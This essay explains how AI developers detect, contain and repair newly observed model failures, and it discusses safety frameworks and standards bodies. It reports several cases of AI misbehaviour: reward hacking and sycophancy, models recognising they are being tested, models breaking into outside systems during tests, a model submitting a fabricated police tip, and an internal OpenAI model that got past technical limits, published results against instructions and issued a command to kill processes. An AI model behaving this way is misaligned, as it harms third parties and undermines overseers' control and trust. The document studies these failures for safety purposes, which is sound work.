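# Developing mitigations for newly observed AI risks while the science is unsettled

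## What does it mean to mitigate a newly observed AI risk?

A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it can range from changing an instruction to halting a training run. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have mitigations for the dangers they already understand. But they keep finding new failure modes, which are distinct ways an AI system goes wrong, such as flattering users or cheating on tasks. Many of these have no playbook (a procedure agreed in advance for who does what when a given kind of problem appears), and the developer has to act while still working out what the problem is.

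The industry also uses "mitigation" more narrowly. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses it to mean protection against severe harm in three main domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour such as AI systems doing AI research on their own. Several failures that developers have had to repair in recent years fall outside these domains, so the wider sense fits practice better.

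### From raw data to public release

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a very large body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filtering out some of what they do not want a model to learn. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections between its processing units, to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained in how to handle requests. It can already have faults. Filtering out documents about weapons does not guarantee that the model lacks the knowledge, because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out,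 it may piece together a dangerous ability from material that was harmless on its own.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers from people or other models. Next, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's resulting behaviour. For longer tasks, such as repairing software, developers build RL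 environments, each with a task, a setting and a scoring rule.

A scoring rule only approximates what the developer wants, and many failures start where the two differ. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. For example, a model may pad its answers because long answers score well, or write code that returns exactly the results the tests look for. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* explains that more capable models may also be better at finding ways to do this. Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, a broad term for a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users want. In a report on its models of summer 2025, Anthropic (2025) counted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as misalignment but distinguished it from sabotage, by which it meant autonomous actions that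 contribute to a later catastrophe.

Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the results satisfy them. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Before an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI ran several sorts in 2025:

- automated tests on fixed sets of questions, covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it felt to use;
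- safety evaluations with the power to block a launch, mostly about harm by a malicious user;
- for the most capable models, tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- a trial with a small share of real users, whose ratings the company compared with those for the existing version.

All of this testing can miss risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a related criticism from a November 2026 Anthropic research paper, that tests which use a single prompt and count refusals may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Testing can also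 cause damage. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed during 2026 that a model undergoing tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

A finished model then becomes part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, content filters, web access and other software to a model such as GPT-5. A system with tools and memory can work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The combined system can have problems that neither the model nor the software has alone.

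Developers often use new systems inside the company before releasing them to the public, and employees' tasks tend to be longer and messier than tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model whose failures surfaced during internal use, after existing evaluations had missed them. Public release brings far more users and far more kinds of use. Developers keep monitoring and updating models after release. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If an update goes wrong, the company may roll it back, returning to an earlier version of the model or an earlier point in its training.

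### Known, foreseen and unforeseen

How well prepared a developer is depends less on the stage at which a problem appears than on whether anyone expected it.

One known risk is that a person asks a model for help with a weapon and words the request to get past its trained refusals. Developers have a tested remedy, which is to add classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained one set of classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a wording that would unlock all the forbidden content. Determined users still sometimes get harmful answers from AI systems, but the developer knows what to measure and can recognise when the remedy fails.

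Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a foreseen risk without a tested remedy. Researchers have worried for years that it may change how a model behaves, and it has become more common. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation of November 2026, which records more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. A comparison of two models is not enough to support thezvi's inference that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always be aware of tests. But as evaluation awareness increases, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and nobody has an established way to correct for this.

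Other failures are ones that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which GPT‑5.1 had picked up a habit of putting small creatures into its metaphors. No evaluation would have looked for this. After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check.

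The boundaries between these classes are blurry. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before an update to GPT‑4o made it a public problem in April 2025, but no pre-deployment test measured it. A failure can also change class. Once someone has seen it, the developer can write an incident-derived evaluation (a test built from a failure in real use) and check every later model for it. Surprises have become regular enough for OpenAI to set up a routine for disclosing them. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months.

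### Four unknowns

When a failure is unforeseen, the developer may not know how often it occurs, what causes it, how much harm it can do, or whether a given fix works.

Frequency was the easiest thing to establish about the goblins, because OpenAI could count words. It found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT‑5.1. The company did not find the figures alarming, and ran a second analysis only some months later, after a larger rise with GPT‑5.4. Rare failures without a telltale word take much more searching. Anthropic went through 141,000 evaluation runs before it reported that its models had broken into three organisations.

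OpenAI found the cause of ChatGPT's goblin mentions after seeing that most came from the "Nerdy" personality it offered at the time. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then examined the reward signal used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal tended to favour answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin over answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit had also spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, in which a habit rewarded in one setting spreads to others, and reusing the model's own answers as training material can strengthen the habit. For failures without such clues, researchers sometimes build a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to show a fault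 so that they can study its causes and cures.

Harm is harder to judge, because what has happened so far may be a poor guide to what could happen. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent a police department a tip about a homicide through an online form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary, Bloomberg) reports the company's view that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House called the same incidents unauthorised and fraudulent use of government systems. Both descriptions can be true, because a false witness statement does little damage if a detective discards it but a lot if he does not, and the developer cannot control which happens.

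OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT‑5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT‑5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT‑5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them. That instruction suppresses the behavior in one product, whereas the training changes address the cause but can only help later models.

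The unknowns also make one another harder to resolve. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions and a developer watches 1,000 sessions after applying a fix, the developer has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures even if the fix does nothing.

### Layers, thresholds and arguments

Since any one measure may fail, developers combine several. The Frontier Model Forum sorts measures against severe harms into five groups and acknowledges weaknesses in most of them. Developers can limit what a model knows by filtering its training data or trying to remove knowledge afterwards, though modest retraining may bring that knowledge back. They can train the model to behave well, but a few dozen harmful examples can undo such training, and too much of it makes a model refuse legitimate medical questions. They can screen inputs and outputs, but this uses computing power, adds delay and produces false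 alarms. They can restrict who uses the model and what it can access. Finally, they can help others prepare, for instance by sharing information about threats.

Defence in depth is an engineering term for using several independent protections, arranged so that one failure does not lead to harm. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers adopting this strategy across training, deployment and later monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also assigns protections to each phase: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

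For some dangers, a developer decides how much protection a model needs by using a frontier safety framework, its published policy linking levels of model capability to required protections. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Usually, the developer tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Using this procedure, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for biological and chemical capabilities.

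Tests do not always show whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. In 2025 several developers released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. These are precautionary safeguards, meaning protections against a risk that no one has shown to exist but that the developer cannot rule out. Some developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Frontier Model Forum cites Anthropic's report on the protections for Claude 4, in which the company explains their design, why it considered the remaining risk low enough, and what must stay in place for that judgment to hold.

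### Who does the work

Safety researchers are often the first people inside a developer to investigate. Anthropic has separate teams for alignment, interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), effects on society, and stress-testing capabilities. Security staff protect the company's systems and, increasingly, other people's systems from its models. After the failures during its tests, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* automatic detection that ends a suspicious test run and alerts a human. Product teams shape how models behave with users, and their wish to ship an improvement can conflict with a researcher's unease. Policy staff deal with governments and affected outsiders. In the October 2026 case, Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

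The most disruptive measures need approval from senior decision-makers. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Employees can also press for such decisions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly been asking whether their most advanced internal models would be safe to release at all.

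Outside the company, users report odd behaviour, specialist firms and academics test models under contract or by special access, and some developers pay members of the public who find weaknesses. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the incidents during its cybersecurity tests, with access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic also asks an internal Stress-Testing Team and some external reviewers whether it has blacked out too much of the public version of its formal risk reports. Governments have started to impose duties too. Since October 2026, the Trump administration has required AI companies to notify the parties that an incident affects. Companies still do most testing themselves, and outsiders know least about the systems that companies use only internally, where some of the newest failures first appear.

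## Why is there no standard playbook?

AI developers have part of a standard playbook. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have published guidance on managing AI risk, some of which covers unexpected failures. This guidance is fairly good on who should be responsible, what to write down and whom to tell, but it gives much less help with explaining a new failure, fixing it and deciding whether the fix is good enough.

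The false police tip of October 2026 is a convenient test case. A developer that learns its model has sent a police department an invented witness statement needs to know what to do the next day.

### What the partial playbooks prescribe

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, with four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", an organisation should have procedures for responding to previously unknown risks, and people with clear responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NIST also offers a companion Playbook of suggested actions, and in July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI with 12 risks and about 200 actions. All of this is voluntary, and NIST warns against treating the Playbook as a checklist. After the police tip, the developer would learn from these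 documents that it should have a procedure, but it would have to write one itself.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to manage its AI work. When something goes wrong, the organisation must correct it, look for the cause, act on the cause if necessary and check that the action worked. Outside auditors can certify that a company complies. But the standard has to suit every kind of organisation, from a bank with a chatbot to a frontier developer, so it doesn't explain how to look for a cause inside a model. A certificate shows that a company has a process for handling faults, but the company's model may still be unsafe.

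The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is closer to frontier development. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. They have to assess each risk, leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests, apply suitable protections and report serious incidents, but they largely choose the protections themselves. A police tip that led to a wrongful arrest might well count as a serious incident, but a tip that a detective threw away probably would not.

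The industry's own catalogue of mitigations is a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, which calls the field nascent and describes its list as a mix of current, emerging and experimental practices. The report recommends testing protections individually, to show where a weakness lies, and together, which can reveal faults that arise only in combination. It covers classifiers and access limits but leaves out risk governance, organisational security and safety culture, so it doesn't address who may order a shutdown. The ISO standard covers governance but not these technical protections.

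The closest thing to a real playbook is older than most of these. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted incident response from cybersecurity to dangerous behaviour that a developer discovers after release. In the preparation stage, the company identifies threats, sets triggers for action and decides who has authority. Staff then monitor the model and pass anything alarming to those people. If they decide to act, the company restricts the model, alerts regulators and helps customers switch to fallback systems. Afterwards it repairs the model, restores service and reviews what happened. The restrictions come in five kinds:

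- blocking particular users;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- removing a capability or feature;
- forbidding certain uses;
- shutting the model down.

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of requests customers can make per hour. Customers use the extra capacity to build autonomous agents, and journalists discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then lifts the restriction several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further protections. The procedure works because the company knows what it changed and can reverse it.

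For the police tip, the same procedure would have the developer switch off form submissions quickly. That would be very useful, but the developer would still have to work out when it was safe to switch them back on. The proposal also assumes that the developer controls access, so it doesn't cover models that anyone can download and run. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers, regulators and standards bodies to agree on an industry-wide version. Three years later, the largest companies were still discussing who would write common standards.

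### What a playbook needs

*A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article by David Snowden and Mary Boone, helps explain why this guidance goes no further. It sorts situations by how clearly people can see the link between cause and effect.

- In a simple setting, everyone can see the link. People recognise the type of problem and apply best practice.
- In a complicated setting, it takes expertise to find the link, and there may be several good answers. People analyse the problem before they respond.
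- In a complex setting, people see the link only in hindsight. They run small experiments that are safe to fail, watch the results and build on what works. Practice emerges from these trials.
- In a chaotic setting, there is no time to look for the link. People act first to stop the damage, and look for patterns once things are stable.

A conventional playbook suits simple settings and some complicated ones, which now include screening requests for weapons instructions. The goblins in ChatGPT's responses were a complex problem until OpenAI traced them to a reward signal, after which the explanation looked obvious. When a model breaks into another company's systems, the problem is chaotic at first, and the developer should stop the run without waiting for an explanation.

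Snowden and Boone offer the scheme as a guide for managers, with no measurement that would settle which setting a problem belongs to, so a company that has neglected its preparation can excuse itself by calling a problem complex. The advice to experiment also assumes that a failed experiment does little harm. That assumption is reasonable when a developer tries a new instruction on a thousand stored conversations, but much less so when it tries out an agent with access to other people's computers.

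### Why developers are still in the trial stage

One reason is that developers often don't know what causes a failure. An air crash investigator who finds a cracked bolt can tell every airline to replace that bolt, but a developer can rarely identify which of a large model's billions of weights are responsible for a behavior. The same symptom may also have several causes, each needing a different fix. A model might flatter people because users rated flattering answers highly, because it learned from flattering examples, or because an instruction told it to be warm. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as an open question whether training a model to behave well can reliably overcome problems such as poorly designed training signals.

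This explains why there is no standard playbook for repairs, but it is a weak reason not to have one for containment, because a developer can withdraw a feature without knowing why the model misused it.

Models also change faster than standards do. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. In the twelve months after November 2025, OpenAI went from GPT‑5.1 to GPT‑6.2 Astra. A fix that worked on one model may not work on the next, and the Frontier Model Forum expects some existing mitigations to become less effective or need updating. A model can also become more capable in use without any changes by its developer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people find new ways to connect a released model to tools or to make it work through long tasks, and that these extensions can appear much faster than a new base model.

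Rapid change is a stronger objection to detailed technical instructions than to general procedures. An emergency plan can outlast the equipment it covers if it specifies who decides, how quickly and on what evidence. Instructions that name a particular classifier will be out of date within months, but a rule that lets the person on duty stop a training run can remain useful for longer.

A playbook also needs a stopping point, which is hard to define while tests are immature. A doctor prescribing an antibiotic knows roughly what recovery looks like, but when a failure disappears from an AI developer's tests, it may be too rare for them to catch, or evaluation awareness may be hiding it. The problem extends well beyond the largest companies. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that a new centre in Mbabane plans to assess AI systems using the ISO standards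 and may offer certification. To do either, it will need validated assessment methods, which someone has yet to develop, and staff trained to use them.

Developers also have few past cases to learn from. Procedures in aviation and medicine draw on long records of similar events, whereas many AI failures are the first of their kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the limits of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. The break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta provide more cases, but a handful is still little to base a procedure on, especially when the models and test conditions differ.

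The amount of evidence about a new failure depends partly on what companies tell one another. If four developers each see a failure twice, each has only two cases to study, but together they have eight to compare. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards when they founded the Forum in 2023. The Forum's 2025 catalogue is a step towards that library. To cover newly observed failures, the library would also need details of what went wrong, what the developer tried and what didn't work.

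Companies have reasons to keep such details to themselves. O'Brien and colleagues list damage to reputation, lost revenue and legal risk, and add that a company that withdraws a model may fall behind a less careful competitor. Coordinating with rivals can also break competition law.

Antitrust concerns seem weaker for sharing technical information than for agreeing to slow development. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as competitors agreeing to restrict output. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former US competition officials doubt that safety work needs a special exemption. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. In a 2014 statement, the government assured companies that they could share technical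 details of cyber threats as long as they left out prices, customers and business plans. That statement offers a model for sharing information about AI failures, but not for agreeing on release dates.

Developers can also share information when it suits them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models. They had a common opponent, and the information didn't embarrass the company that supplied it. It is harder for a company to tell a rival that its own model misbehaved. OpenAI's routine misalignment reports suggest that this reluctance can weaken, and companies could close this part of the gap without any scientific advance.

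### The objection from safety engineering

Engineers have long had to build things that nobody has built before, and they learn what can go wrong not only from accidents but also from hazard analysis, a group of methods for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. A critic can fairly say that AI developers use scientific uncertainty as an excuse when they have neglected methods designed to deal with it.

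Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, software and managers, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. For each command, they ask when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon would be dangerous. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise and what constraint would prevent it.

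Analysts applying the method to an agent that can fill in web forms might begin with the loss "an innocent person comes under suspicion". The hazardous condition is that a public authority receives a factual claim nobody has checked. The dangerous command is "submit", given without a person's approval. The resulting constraint is that the software should hold any statement to an authority until someone approves it. To identify this constraint, the analysts would only have to notice that the agent could submit a form. They wouldn't have to foresee that a model would claim to remember seeing a suspect, or know why it did.

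Flattery is harder to handle this way because each compliment may be harmless on its own, and the harm may build up over weeks of conversation. But analysts can diagram the company's release process as well as the model. In that process, the dangerous command is to launch an update when staff have raised a concern that no test measures. OpenAI was in that position with sycophancy in April 2025, so the method might have exposed the missing feedback.

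Collman, Rogero and Brewer take the objection further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote it in April 2025 as part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but they don't claim to speak for the whole institute.

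Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield, where people should avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and find some way not to step on the ones they can't detect. They find that most of the frameworks address the first task, a few make some progress on the second, and the third is largely absent. Treating a model below every threshold as acceptable is safe only if the developer has foreseen nearly every danger and its tests rarely miss anything. No framework includes an estimate of how likely either assumption is to be wrong.

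Collman and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's March 2025 policy. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. They reply that not understanding a danger is no justification for leaving it out, though a low estimate of the danger would be. They also note that the frameworks treat test results as showing what a model can do, when a test shows only the minimum it can do.

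Collman and colleagues argue that other industries assume they have missed some risks. Oil companies treat a risk as known when managers have formally recorded it and either accepted it or planned for it, and they investigate accidents and near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones. Nuclear plants have enough backup protection to survive several unprecedented failures at once. NASA publishes estimates of the probability of disaster and the probability at which it would stop. Collman and colleagues want AI developers to quantify their total risk, including the part they can't identify, and to halt when the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

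### How far the objection goes

Developers can reply that they already use some of these methods. In threat modelling, developers and outside experts work through how someone could cause severe harm, and the Frontier Model Forum describes this as the basis for choosing and testing protections. Defence in depth and safety cases both come from older engineering fields, and Collman and colleagues credit Anthropic for borrowing safety cases. Routines like OpenAI's misalignment reports resemble the oil companies' practice of turning unknown risks into known ones. Developers have also revised several of the five frameworks since the review, which covered the 2023 version of OpenAI's.

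A more basic reply is that an invented number can mislead, and NASA's own history gives this some support. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A decision based on the managers' figure would have been worse than one that treated the risk as unknown.

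But the same history also supports Collman and colleagues, who accept that early numbers will be guesses and want companies to publish them so that others can object. The engineers' and managers' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, and asking for figures revealed this. If one team at an AI developer thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and another thinks 0.001%, the chief executive should know that before approving it. The figures can be useful in this way even if they aren't accurate enough to settle the decision.

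Frontier AI lacks the decades of operating experience that today's nuclear plants benefit from, so early reactors are a fairer comparison. They show how engineers can allow for accidents they don't fully understand. In 1950 a safety committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission used a rule of thumb for how far a reactor should be from the public: R = 0.01√P, where R is distance in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing a million kilowatts of heat would need 10 miles. The committee assumed that a severe release could happen and didn't need to know which fault would cause it.

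AI developers can take similar precautions by isolating a new model, giving it few permissions and extending them slowly. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that good engineering tries to design hazards out rather than respond to accidents, but they argue for having a response plan as well, because model behaviour is hard to predict even with testing. This seems right, because developers can use hazard analysis to identify dangerous permissions and missing feedback before anything goes wrong, but not to explain why a model developed a new behaviour or to confirm that retraining has removed it.

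The objection holds against developers who use unsettled science to excuse poor preparation, but it doesn't show that another industry has a complete playbook they could use. One can also accept it to this extent without agreeing with Collman and colleagues that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence. The main disagreement is over what a developer should do when it can't bound the remaining risk. Collman and colleagues would have it stop, while the companies have generally added protections and continued.

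### The planned standards body

The most ambitious attempt to write common rules began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms fund to police them under a federal regulator's supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among his supporters. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It would be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, a government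 agency, and could block releases from its first day.

The White House considered a plan similar to Hassabis's (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The plan stalled, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies carried on without it, and had been discussing a standards body even before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

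OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed people who spoke to a single outlet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

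*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of a report by The Information, gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided who would be members, whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that already does some. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were unlikely to face assessment in the first round. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products.

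A body like SAFA could help with two of the obstacles to a playbook. Common incident reports would let developers compare cases, and common tests would help them tell whether one company's fix works on another company's model. Neither would explain a failure that researchers don't yet understand, and a procedure written too early could lock in a bad test. Enforcement is also a problem, as Stan found no account of what SAFA could do to a company that ignored it.

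Some critics think the companies shouldn't write the rules at all. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, compares letting them do so with Meta's earlier experiments in governing itself, which she believes served mainly to hold off regulators. She points out that the United States has successfully regulated risky new technologies before, from railways to nuclear power, and she favours mandatory testing and independent supervision. Her argument is more about who should control a playbook than what it should contain, since a government regulator would face the same shortage of validated tests. But a regulator could compel companies to hand over the evidence needed to improve those tests.

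SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and other commitments have moved ahead of it. In November, several developers signed a French-led call for independent assessment and better incident reporting, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei argued at the end of that month that only legislation could secure widespread compliance. The nearest deadlines are in a voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies, including the three behind SAFA. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

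## How does a team get from a first sighting to a fix?

Developers have fair guidance on how to stop a misbehaving model but much less on how to repair one. In July 2026, OpenAI described a case that covers everything from the first odd behaviour to the model's return to use.

### The long-running model

OpenAI let only its own staff use the model, which it designed to work alone for very long periods on open-ended problems. Around May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. Such work takes persistence, but persistence also gives a model more chances to do something unwanted. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past technical limits to finish its task.

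In an internal OpenAI test, the model received conflicting instructions while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to publish them publicly on GitHub. The model found a real improvement and published it on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak exposed only a useful training trick, but OpenAI would have closed the entry just as late if it had contained something confidential.

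OpenAI's evaluations had missed such behaviour. Many of its safety controls checked actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In a session lasting days, every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused.

OpenAI was able to pause access to the model early because few people were using it and the company was monitoring them. But in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who called the model a "well loved system" and said that withdrawing it slowed the company's own work.

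Staff then built tests from the failures. They wanted the tests to resemble real use in content and length, since a model that behaves well for ten minutes may not do so for ten hours. OpenAI reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests the model had not just learned to pass them.

The staff also found a partial explanation: OpenAI's models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. A user may say "post only on Slack" at the start, and the model must still follow this instruction after many hours of other work. After OpenAI trained the model to remember better, it kept to the intended behaviour for longer.

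thezvi doubts that forgetting was the real trouble. He thinks the model's goals were overriding its instructions, and he objects that the company mostly catches bad attempts and has not removed the motivation to make them. OpenAI gave memory only as one example of its work on the model's behaviour, so both views could be partly right, but they call for different repairs. Reminding a model of a rule helps if it has forgotten the rule, and does much less if it remembers the rule and breaks it anyway. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the two.

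It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. This offered some protection in case the memory explanation was incomplete. It also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

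To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. At least one of those judgements looks generous, because the model had issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage only because it timed out, and a severity rating based on the damage it could have done might be higher.

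OpenAI then restored limited access under continued monitoring. Several weeks later it had seen no "serious circumvention" of the safeguards, though thezvi points out that this wording suggests there were some less serious ones. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and the company kept tuning them to interrupt people less often without weakening them. Starting strict makes sense when the users are employees, because a false alarm only takes up some of their time. But the company can't keep the safeguards that strict forever, since people who see too many alarms tend to approve the flagged actions without checking them.

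### The missing figures

OpenAI doesn't say how often the model misbehaved, how many situations it replayed, what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, or how often they raised false alarms. It also doesn't say how long the pause lasted or what result would have kept the model out of use.

A small sample would leave the safeguards' miss rate very uncertain. If OpenAI replayed ten unwanted actions and the safeguards caught nine, the 95% confidence interval for the share they miss would run from under 1% to over 40%. OpenAI also introduced the retraining, the monitor and the new user controls together, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. If most of the improvement came from the monitor, the model itself may have changed little.

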